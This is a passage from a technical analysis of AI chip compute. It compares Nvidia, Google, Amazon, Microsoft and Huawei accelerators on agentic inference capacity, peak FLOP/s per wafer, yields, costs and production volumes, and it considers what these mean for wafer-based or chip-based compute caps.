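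Kimi K2.6 illustrates why memory capacity and links between chips matter so much here, though the index may assume a different model. Epoch AI's figures imply a cache of about 35 kilobytes per token, so one user with 262,000 tokens needs 9.2 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 TB of memory. The model's parameters take up 0.5 TB at 4 bits, which leaves room for 68 users, or 8.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, enough for about 2,200 users, or 31 per chip. Users per chip rose 3.6 times while memory per chip only doubled, because 72 chips, rather than eight, now share one copy of the parameters.

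Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated that the agentic capacity of all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 was 4.6 times as high as a year earlier (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their 8-bit peak was 2.6 times as high. Most of this gap is explained by the difference between chips such as the GB300 and the H200. By the index, a GB300 can do 8 times as much agentic work as an H200, but its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high.

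Both numbers include the growth in the number of chips, so neither is a growth rate per chip. Their ratio is more useful for judging a measure of compute. In one year, the agentic capacity per unit of peak 8-bit compute, averaged over the world's stock of chips, grew 1.8-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for 73% of agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak compute, so a unit of peak compute on a Blackwell chip provided 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as a unit on other chips, on average.

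There are good reasons not to extend this trend. Rubin does not repeat the move from 8 to 72 linked chips, which probably contributed much of the gain. On the index, Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300, which is less than the 3.5-fold increase in 8-bit peak but more than the 1.6-fold increase at 16 bits. Rubin's memory is 2.75 times as fast as the GB300's but no larger. New sales are already growing more slowly than the stock. According to the iXBT article, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier.

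The index is also a model rather than a measurement, and it ignores how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by the same proportion. But the 4.6 figure is too high if the newest chips fall further short than older ones, which could happen because developers have had years to tune the older chips' software.

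Agentic gains in benchmarks still exceed the gain in peak, and in some they are far above 8 times. AgentPerf, a test by Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a system can run while each receives tokens at or above a set speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a factor of 41.

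Requiring a minimum speed per user exaggerates the difference between chips when the older one can barely meet it. If every user of Kimi K2.6 must receive 60 tokens per second, each token can take at most 16.7 milliseconds. The eight-chip H200 server takes 13 milliseconds to read the parameters, which leaves less than 4 for reading the users' caches. The GB300 rack reads the parameters in 0.9 milliseconds, which leaves almost 16. Each GB300 can therefore read 7 times as much cache per token as each H200, although its memory is only 1.7 times as fast. NVIDIA claims up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Rubin than for the GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user. This is a best case of the same kind, and the index's factor of 2.2 is a better guide to the average.

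### Where peak overstates growth and where it understates it

| Gain per chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Inference Performance Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to H100 | 7.9 | not comparable | 3.7 | no figure |
| H200 to GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 8 |
| GB300 to Rubin | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.2 |

Peak arithmetic speed measures growth most reliably for training. Arithmetic is also the bottleneck for prefill and for generating images and video, according to *Hardware*, a guide from Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. For all these workloads, peak speed overstates growth when a chip is new, but only by a little compared with the growth itself. Rubin's 8-bit peak could mislead more, because any 16-bit work in the mix keeps the chip below that peak.

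The speed of generating text with small batches and short contexts follows memory bandwidth. Peak compute overstated the growth in this speed by a factor of 2.1 from the V100 to the H100, and still overstated it from the H200 to the GB300. For Rubin, the 16-bit peak understates the gain and the 8-bit peak overstates it.

Peak compute is most misleading for agents with long cached contexts, where it understated the gain from the H200 to the GB300 by a factor of 3.2. These agents' share of demand is probably growing faster than any other workload's, so a regulator who tracked only peak compute between 2025 and 2026 would have missed more than half of the growth in the chip stock's capacity to run them.

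Adding a second measure for memory would help, and US export policy already does this. The 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 exports to China limits TPP and also caps memory bandwidth at 6.5 TB/s. But HBM bandwidth is a poor measure for some designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's accelerators have no HBM. They keep data in memory on the die, which can deliver 150 TB/s, but this bandwidth would count as zero under a limit written for HBM.

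## Custom accelerators against GPUs: computing power per wafer

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI accelerators for their own data centres. These chips are more specialised for matrix multiplication than GPUs, but the evidence is mixed on whether they get more computing power from each wafer. At 16 bits, Google's TPU v4 gets more than the A100, its TPU v6e gets roughly as much as the H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 probably gets somewhat less than the H100. The custom chips have a clearer advantage in price, which is due more to lower profit margins than to better use of silicon.

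### How a systolic array saves area

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each contain a multiplier and an adder. To multiply by a matrix of model parameters, the chip first loads one parameter into each cell. Input numbers then enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right every clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its parameter, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished results come out at the bottom.

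An array of n × n cells does n² multiply-adds per cycle but takes in only n new inputs. A 128 × 128 array does 16,384 multiply-adds for 128 inputs, and a 256 × 256 array does 65,536 for 256, so four times the arithmetic needs only twice the input. Because the cells pass numbers directly to their neighbours, the chip does not have to fetch them from a register for every step. The compiler also plans most of the data movement before the program runs, whereas a GPU does much of its scheduling in hardware. A TPU can therefore use fewer schedulers, registers and general-purpose cores, which should leave more area for multipliers.

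The H100 does 270,336 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, spread over 528 tensor cores. The TPU v6e's peak of 918 trillion FLOP/s corresponds to four arrays of 256 × 256 cells at 1.75 GHz, or 262,144 multiply-adds per cycle. The two chips do almost the same amount of arithmetic per cycle, but the TPU has far fewer separate units to control. This probably saves only a modest amount, because tensor cores have already removed most of a GPU's instruction overhead.

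Large arrays work poorly on matrices that do not fit them. A 128 × 128 block of parameters fills only a quarter of a 256 × 256 array. A 300 × 300 matrix needs four passes through the same array and uses 34% of the cells on average, compared with 61% on a 128 × 128 array. Programmers can often choose shapes that fit, but this takes work. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) describes optimisations for one open model, including less padding (filling unused cells with zeros) and new code for its attention and expert layers.

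TPUs have programmable vector units and can run many kinds of model, so Lupa.cz's *Podívejte se, co asi budí šéfa Nvidie ze spaní* slightly overstates their contrast with programmable GPUs when it describes TPU circuits as fixed for matrix multiplication. But some of a TPU's area reflects Google's own needs. Google originally designed its SparseCores for recommendation models, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. These units take up area without adding to peak matrix throughput.

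### TPU, Trainium and Maia

| Chip | Volume production from | TSMC process | Compute dies | Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Dense 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | by 2022 | 7 nm | 1 | 275 | 275 |
| TPU v5p | around the end of 2023 | 5 nm | 1 | 459 | 918 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | late 2024 | 5 nm | 1 | 918 | 1,836 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | second half of 2025 | 3 nm | 2 | 2,307 | 4,614 |
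| Trainium2 | late 2024 | 5 nm | 2 | 667 | 1,299 |
| Trainium3 | 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | 671 | 2,517 |
| Maia 200 | 2026 | 3 nm | 1 | about 1,270 | about 5,070 |

The peaks are the designers' own specifications. Early TPUs had lower peaks than Nvidia's chips of the same period. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) give three reasons in *TPUv7*: Google valued reliability over maximum speed, its recommendation models needed less arithmetic per byte, and it had no outside customers to impress with peak figures.

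Google changed its approach once large language models became its main concern. The v6e has twice the peak compute of the v5p on the same node and, according to Patel and colleagues, a similar silicon area. Google made each array four times as large, so the doubled peak implies half as many arrays if the clock speed is the same. Google was partly catching up with Nvidia, since the v5p had less than half the H100's peak.

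The TPU v7 (Ironwood) has 2.5 times the v6e's peak 16-bit throughput, but only 1.26 times as much per die. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) describes it as the first TPU with more than one compute die, which freed Google from the reticle limit. Unlike the B200, the v7 appears to software as two devices. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* explains that each die has its own 96 GB of memory and that the split makes the chip cheaper to manufacture. Under a quota on separately programmable processors, one Ironwood would count as two.

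For 2026, Google split its TPU line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. ServerNews' *Для обучения и инференса — Google анонсировала ИИ-ускорители TPU 8t и TPU 8i* gives the 8t a 4-bit peak of 12,600 trillion operations per second. It also reports that the 8i replaces the SparseCores with a unit that speeds up communication between chips. According to Lupa.cz, a group of 1,152 TPU 8i chips has an 8-bit peak of 11.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10,100 trillion per chip.

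ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) calls the 8t about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood. That ratio matches the one between the 8t's full cluster at 4-bit precision and Ironwood's at 8-bit. If the 8t runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, each chip is only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood chip at equal precision.

Amazon's Trainium chips also use systolic arrays. From Trainium2 to Trainium3, peak 8-bit throughput almost doubled while peak 16-bit throughput hardly changed. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 will serve models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That chip is four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Rubin is similarly unbalanced, so several designers have evidently used their new transistors mainly for low-precision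 arithmetic.

### Peak FLOP/s per square millimetre and per wafer

Google put the TPU v4's die at under 600 mm². For the later chips, the areas have to be estimated.

The TPU v6e has a single die, so its area cannot exceed the reticle limit of 858 mm². Its area is probably not far below that limit, because Google used two dies in Ironwood partly to get past it. A range of 650 to 858 mm² seems reasonable.

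Manufacturing costs suggest that Trainium2 has about as much silicon as the TPU v5p, whose silicon area is similar to the v6e's. Epoch AI puts the cost of a v5p at $2,300 to $2,900. Trainium2 has almost the same amount of memory and costs Amazon about $4,000, including payments to outside design firms. If its two dies total 650 to 858 mm², each is 325 to 429 mm², though the extra cost could also mean more silicon.

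The best clue to the TPU v7's die size comes from wafers that TSMC could divert from phones. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that about 109,000 such wafers, of the 3 nm family, would yield roughly 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. If Rubin's dies are 800 mm² and yields are equal, the ratio implies about 410 mm² for each TPU v7 die.

Maia 200 has more than 140 billion transistors, which would take up about 670 mm² at Rubin's density.

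| Chip | Area per compute die, mm² | 16-bit peak per mm², trillion FLOP/s | 16-bit peak per wafer, quadrillion FLOP/s | 8-bit peak per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 nm** | | | | |
| A100 | 826 | 0.38 | 19.5 | 39 |
| TPU v4 | under 600 | over 0.46 | about 25 or more | about 25 or more |
| **5 nm family** | | | | |
| H100 | 814 | 1.21 | 63 | 126 |
| B200 | 800–858 | 1.3–1.4 | 67–73 | 134–146 |
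| TPU v6e | 650–858 (estimate) | 1.1–1.4 | 55–76 | 109–152 |
| Trainium2 | 325–429 (estimate) | 0.8–1.0 | 44–60 | 86–117 |
| **3 nm family** | | | | |
| Rubin | about 800 | 2.5 | 130 | 567 |
| TPU v7 | about 410 (estimate) | 2.8 | 160 | 320 |
| Maia 200 | 670–858 (estimate) | 1.5–1.9 | 76–101 | 302–404 |

These figures count all complete dies on a wafer, before yield losses. Comparisons are fairest between chips made on the same process node. The TPU v7 provides far more computing power per wafer than the B200, but part of that lead comes from the denser transistors of its TSMC node.

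On 7 nm, the TPU v4 provides at least 28% more 16-bit compute per wafer than the A100. The A100 probably leads at 8 bits, because the TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. On 5 nm, the TPU v6e provides between 13% less and 21% more compute per wafer than the H100, so the two are roughly level. Trainium2 provides 4 to 30% less than the H100 before yield losses.

The 3 nm result is the least certain. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the TPU v7 provides 1.24 times as much 16-bit compute per wafer as Rubin, but only 0.56 times as much 8-bit compute. Their figures imply about 13 Rubin compute dies and 27 TPU dies per wafer, although a wafer can fit 60 or more dies of Rubin's size. The estimate may also cover the CPUs and network chips that TSMC makes on the same node. If Rubin systems need more of these other chips than TPU systems do, the TPU's dies are larger than 410 mm², and above about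 500 mm² Rubin would lead at 16 bits too.

Yield could also change the order, because Trainium2's smaller dies are less likely to have defects. With the repairable shares assumed earlier for the H100 and a defect density of 0.1, Trainium2 would provide between 24% less and 17% more computing power per wafer than the H100.

Large arrays may be harder to repair, though. Nvidia can switch off a few of the H100's 144 SMs, whereas losing one of the v6e's four arrays would reduce its peak compute by a quarter. Designers can avoid most of that loss by building spare rows or columns into an array. Without salvage, a 750 mm² die would yield only 47%, compared with 72 to 85% for the H100.

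TPUs may reach a larger share of their peak speed in practice than Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues report that in matrix tests designed to maximise speed, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their peak and Blackwell chips 70-odd percent, because the chips could not sustain the clock speed on which the peak is based. Patel and colleagues think a skilled TPU user could reach 40% of peak in training, compared with 30% on a GB300. If so, a TPU wafer would deliver a third more usable compute than a GB300 wafer with the same peak, but this has not been measured.

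### Lower margins explain most of the price advantage

Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive gave its price as $30,000 to $40,000. Per unit of peak 16-bit performance, the B200 costs about three times as much as the TPU to buy but only 1.3 times as much to make. The difference in markup accounts for the remaining factor of 2.3. Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders it from TSMC, earns a gross margin of around 60% on TPUs, while Nvidia's overall margin is about 75% and its margin on the B200 appears to be higher.

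Benchmarks are consistent with this. At 100 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $0.181 per million tokens on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. Ironwood's throughput was lower, but its hourly cost was lower by a larger proportion. All three chips ran the model at 8 bits, so the comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips' advantage of native 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

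If a chip designer accepted a lower margin, the cap on wafers would not loosen. But the chips would be cheaper, so buyers could afford more of them and would reach the cap sooner.

### The jump in TPU shipments in 2026

The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The growth splits into two factors:

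2.0 = 1.65 (chips) × 1.21 (computing power per chip)

The average TPU rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, which does not require any individual model to have improved. At 8 bits, a v6e is worth 0.93 H100s and a v7 is worth 2.33. If 81% of the second quarter's chips were v7s and the rest v6es, the average would have been 2.1. Switching entirely to v7s would then have raised it by 13%, even though Google was already using both models.

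The rest of the increase would need a stronger chip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter ending in early August. On paper, an 8i is worth about 5.1 H100s at 8 bits, so a mix of 6% 8is and 94% v7s would average 2.5 H100s per chip. Other mixes would also fit, and because the published totals are rounded, the true average could be below that of the v7.

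The mix of models in production can change abruptly. Epoch AI understands that TPU production usually switches quickly from one model to its successor, while Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Growth of 21% per quarter would more than double the average computing power per chip in a year, but a change in the mix cannot raise that average above the computing power of the strongest model on sale.

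A producer facing a cap on chips could use the same effect deliberately. Suppose it sells equal numbers of a one-die and a two-die accelerator, both built from the same die. Dropping the smaller model would raise the average from 1.5 dies per chip to 2, so the same quota of chips would provide a third more computing power. Under a cap on wafers, dropping it would leave total computing power unchanged.

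### What a limit on wafers rewards

TSMC's 3 nm capacity already limits wafer supply somewhat as a cap would. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that these wafers had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck, and that TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for another two years because it lacked factory space. They expected AI chips and related CPUs and network chips to take up just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, almost entirely displacing phone and PC chips.

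Limited capacity does not automatically go to the design with the most FLOP/s per wafer. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC gives AI companies priority because they pay more per wafer and are driving its growth. Those companies care about memory, software and links between chips as well as FLOP/s. A GPU that runs every customer's programs can be worth more than a TPU with the same peak FLOP/s. Google may prefer its own TPU even if a GPU would provide slightly more FLOP/s per wafer.

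A legal cap on wafers would give companies more reason to improve compute per wafer. If they could trade their allocations, moving wafers from Trainium2 to the B200 would raise total 16-bit peak by 12 to 65% on the estimates above, without a new chip or process. Designers would also have a stronger incentive to replace general-purpose circuits with matrix units and to favour short number formats. Google's v6e achieved a large gain of this kind, with twice the v5p's peak on the same node and about the same silicon. But that only brought Google roughly level with the H100, so a design that already uses its area well would have less to gain.

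## Chinese accelerators on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes, 2019 to 2026

TSMC made every chip compared so far. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, lost open access to TSMC in 2020 and now relies on SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. Under mid-range assumptions about yield, a wafer of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, provides slightly more 16-bit computing power than an A100 wafer and about a third as much as an H100 wafer. Most of the shortfall against the H100 comes from SMIC's older process and lower yield, and little of it comes from Huawei's chip design.

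### Making 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet light

Export controls keep SMIC from buying lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 193 nm. The wavelength limits how closely a machine can print lines in one exposure:

**smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA**

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so their smallest possible pitch is 71 nm. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 can reach about 20 nm.

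The tightest metal lines on SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nm apart, according to Tom's Hardware. That is less than half the DUV limit, so doubling the number of lines would not be enough, and SMIC uses quadruple patterning. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats both sides of each with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating these steps doubles the number again, and further exposures cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that some layers apparently go through up to four exposures.

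A layer with four exposures takes four times as much machine time as a layer with one, so each machine finishes fewer wafers. The extra coating and etching steps also create more chances for a defect. The patterns must also line up, and Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that edge placement errors become more serious as multi-patterning gets more aggressive.

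JP Morgan analysts estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar TSMC nodes, according to Tom's Hardware. The longer cycle probably also slows yield improvement, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change worked.

A factory can get good yields without EUV. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which it used for the A100, had no EUV layers either, and TSMC reported a low defect density for it within a year.

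SMIC's second-generation 7 nm-class process, N+2, shipped in 2023, five years after TSMC's N7, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). Its successor, N+3, packs transistors more densely. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and described the process as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm technology.

Different analysts describe N+3 as a 5, 6 or 7 nm process. SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030 and found that N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV, but less mature and more expensive. Tom's Hardware lists some design changes that probably helped raise the density, such as using fewer fins per transistor and placing electrical contacts directly over the gates. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC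 process used for Rubin.

### From the Ascend 910 to the 950

| Chip | Main years | Maker of the compute dies | Compute dies | Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019–2020 | TSMC, 7 nm with EUV | 1 | 256 |
| Ascend 910B | 2024 | TSMC and SMIC | 1 of about 665 mm² | up to about 390 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | TSMC and SMIC | 2 of about 665 mm² | about 780 |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | SMIC, N+3 | 2 of about 400 mm² | about 500 (inferred) |

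In 2019 Huawei's original Ascend 910 had about twice the peak speed of Nvidia's V100. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists the 910's peak as 256 trillion FLOP/s across 32 cores. Nvidia's A100 overtook it in 2020. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that production of the 910 stopped that same year, when the US government barred Huawei from using TSMC.

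*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the 910C as two identical compute dies in one package, each with 24 matrix cores. SemiAnalysis gives 300 quadrillion FLOP/s for a system of 384 chips, or 781 trillion per chip and 391 trillion per die. Each core is therefore about twice as fast as a core on the original 910. The 910B has a single die, and the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC can be used in either the 910B or the 910C.

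Huawei obtained those dies despite the ban. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese intermediary. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues thought TSMC's contribution was small compared with SMIC's. A year later, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that TSMC had supplied more than 2.9 million dies and that Huawei would have shipped far fewer chips without them.

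Those dies could have been enough for every Ascend Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The same analysts count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These chips contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC did make Ascend dies in these years, but its output and yield are hard to infer from Ascend shipments. Lockwood quotes an article that attributes the 910C's dies to SMIC, whereas Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies inside.

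Huawei moved to smaller dies on N+3 for the 950. Epoch AI gives peaks of 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, but none at 16 bits. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, as on the H100, the 16-bit peak is about 500 trillion, or 36% less than the 910C's. McGuire sees this decline as a sign that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips domestically. Epoch AI's explanation is that smaller dies yield better on an immature process.

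### Computing power per SMIC wafer

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone processor. Under the Poisson model, that implies a defect density of 0.26 per cm², which we use for the low and middle estimates.

The low estimate includes only defect-free dies, which are 18% of the 665 mm² dies on a wafer. For the middle estimate, we assume that 60% of the die is repairable, as in our lower assumption for the H100, and get a yield of 50%. For the high estimate, we keep this repairable share but use a defect density of 0.1 per cm², about what TSMC published for its 7 and 5 nm nodes. The A100 and H100 figures use the same assumptions as the high estimate.

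| Wafer | Gross dies | Yield | Good dies | 16-bit peak per wafer, quadrillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, low | 80 | 18% | 14 | 5.6 |
| 910C, middle | 80 | 50% | 40 | 15.7 |
| 910C, high | 80 | 77% | 62 | 24.1 |
| A100 | 62 | 72% | 45 | 14.0 |
| H100 | 63 | 72% | 46 | 45.3 |

The high estimate fits the dies that TSMC made but is too optimistic for SMIC. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's 7 nm yields poor, and Tom's Hardware writes that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC on equivalent nodes. The low estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Huawei can presumably sell some dies with a faulty core switched off. But each core provides a twenty-fourth of the die's peak performance, so switching one off reduces performance more than it would on an A100.

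At the middle estimate, an H100 wafer provides 2.9 times as much computing power as a 910C wafer. The gap has four parts:

2.9 ≈ 1.94 (node) × 1.06 (design) × 1.44 (yield) × 0.97 (edge)

SMIC's N+2 process is in the same class as the A100's, so it should trail the H100's process by about as much as the A100's does. The H100 has 1.5 times the A100's transistor density and a clock about 1.3 times as fast.

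**Design.** The 910C does 0.59 trillion FLOP/s per square millimetre, compared with 0.38 for the A100 and 1.21 for the H100. After accounting for the difference in process, its design is considerably better than that of the A100, which is several years older, and only about 6% behind the H100's. The 6% figure credits the H100's faster clock to the process, as Nvidia does. If we count the clock as part of the design, the gap due to process shrinks to a factor of 1.5 and the gap due to design grows to a factor of 1.4.

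**Yield** is the least certain factor. It rises to 4.1 at the low estimate, which would put the H100 wafer ahead by 8 times. The factor of 0.97 reflects the smaller Ascend die, which wastes slightly less silicon at the wafer's edge.

Packaging losses widen the gap. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei, compared with at least 95% for TSMC's mature process. If the H100's packaging yield is 97%, its advantage per wafer grows from 2.9 times to 3.5 times.

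McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 in use, although its peak performance is 79% as high. Software probably accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

By the same method, the 950 probably provides more computing power per wafer than the 910C, although it provides a third less per chip and McGuire reads it as a step backward. At the middle estimate, a wafer yields 95 good 400 mm² dies for the 950, compared with 40 good dies for the 910C. The 950 dies have a combined peak of 23.6 quadrillion FLOP/s, 50% more than the 910C dies. If only perfect dies are counted, the gain is 130%. N+3 may have more defects than N+2, but at the middle estimate the defect density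 would have to double to cancel the gain.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 chips | none |
| McGuire, median assumption | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high assumption | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues (2025) | 805,000 | about 300,000 with domestic memory only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 dates from June 2025 and covers all AI chips made in China. Patel and colleagues reject it because SMIC could make more than a million dies a year with a small part of its capacity. That argument is incomplete, since they also believe memory limits production more than dies do. A stronger objection is that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. If the department meant only chips with dies made in China, though, its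 figure could be compatible with shipments of 800,000.

The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because of memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year. In Epoch AI's later model, enough is left for some of the 430,000 910Cs forecast for 2026. The model also includes 750,000 units of the 950PR, a version of the 950 with slower memory that probably isn't HBM. Only about 240,000 of the model's 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM.

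Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is a similar number, but it counts chips with two dies each, which need at least 3 million dies. The plan is older than the estimate, which may explain part of the difference.

SMIC's wafer supply is unlikely to limit Huawei's production of the 950. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 28,000 wafers at our middle yield or 53,000 at our low yield, assuming an 80% packaging yield. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so the 950 needs about 5 to 10% of a year's capacity at that rate. A wafer cap set near SMIC's current capacity would therefore not restrain Huawei until China has more memory.

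A data centre in Inner Mongolia provides a partial check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site holds 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If all were 910Cs, there would be about 100,000 of them. That would be half a year's output at the Commerce Department's figure, which makes the figure harder to believe as a count of all shipments. The estimate doesn't establish whether Huawei shipped 400,000 chips or 800,000. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre.

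McGuire writes that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and that its best chip reached 80% of the A100's performance.

### Falling behind per chip, growing in volume

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to its published roadmap. The 970 would reach about 4,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, close to the 4,500 trillion of the B200, which shipped four years earlier. Nvidia plans to release Feynman in 2028.

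Most of Huawei's planned gain in compute per chip would come from using more silicon per chip. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to use SMIC's N+3 process again and the 970 to use a successor with only 20% more transistors per square millimetre. If Huawei meets its targets, a cap on the number of chips would allow four times as much compute after two years, while a cap on wafers would allow perhaps 20% more, plus whatever SMIC gains in yield.

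Huawei has been falling behind in peak performance per chip since 2020. McGuire put the best US chips at five times Huawei's best in late 2025 and projected a ratio of 17 by late 2027. Epoch AI expects about 17.5 in 2027. These ratios use low-precision number formats, in which Rubin is unusually fast. At 16 bits, Rubin has about 8 times the 950's peak and 5 times the 910C's. The gap is widening by either measure, but the choice of format accounts for half of the largest ratio.

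On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in total computing power in 2026. Huawei's chip output, the basis of the case that it is catching up, nearly doubles from 800,000 to 1.5 million, while Nvidia's rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. But the computing power of Huawei's output grows by only about half, to 880,000 H100-equivalents, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Nvidia's grows about 2.5-fold, to 23 million. Huawei's total therefore falls from roughly 6% of Nvidia's to under 4%, or to about 5% if we count Nvidia's mix of chips at 16-bit precision.

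The evidence that China is catching up is stronger for what it can make without foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028. The forecast depends on a rapid expansion at CXMT, China's largest memory maker. From 2028 on, weak chips would limit Huawei more than scarce memory would. Its main remedy is to stack logic dies vertically, which it doesn't plan to do in the Ascend line until 2030.

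### One wafer number, unequal computing power

Suppose an agreement allowed two countries 10,000 AI wafers each, one with access to TSMC's 3 nm process and the other only to SMIC's N+3. At the yield assumed for the H100, the first could make Rubin dies with a combined 16-bit peak of about 950,000 H100-equivalents. At the middle yield estimate for SMIC, the second could make Ascend 950 dies with a combined peak of about 240,000, a quarter as much. At 8 bits the ratio is nearly 9 to 1. An equal cap on chips instead of wafers would widen the gap to 8 to 1 at 16 bits and 17.5 to 1 at 8 bits.

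A wafer quota four times as large would temporarily make up for the second country's disadvantage in 16-bit computing power. If SMIC lowered its defect density to 0.1, the same 10,000 wafers would provide 29% more computing power without any change to the chip. TSMC would gain less from reducing defects, but a new TSMC node would widen the gap.

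## Wafer prices and computing power per dollar, 2017 to 2026

A wafer made on the process used for Nvidia's B200 costs about 4.6 times as much as one made on the process used for the V100. Peak computing power per wafer grew roughly ninefold between the two chips, so a dollar spent on wafers buys only about twice as many FLOP/s. Performance per dollar grew faster for buyers of finished chips, by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 on Epoch AI's measure, or by about 40% a year if every chip is measured at 16-bit precision. Wafers make up only 2 to 3% of the price of a B200, so their rising cost has done little to slow the growth of computing power.

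### What a wafer costs

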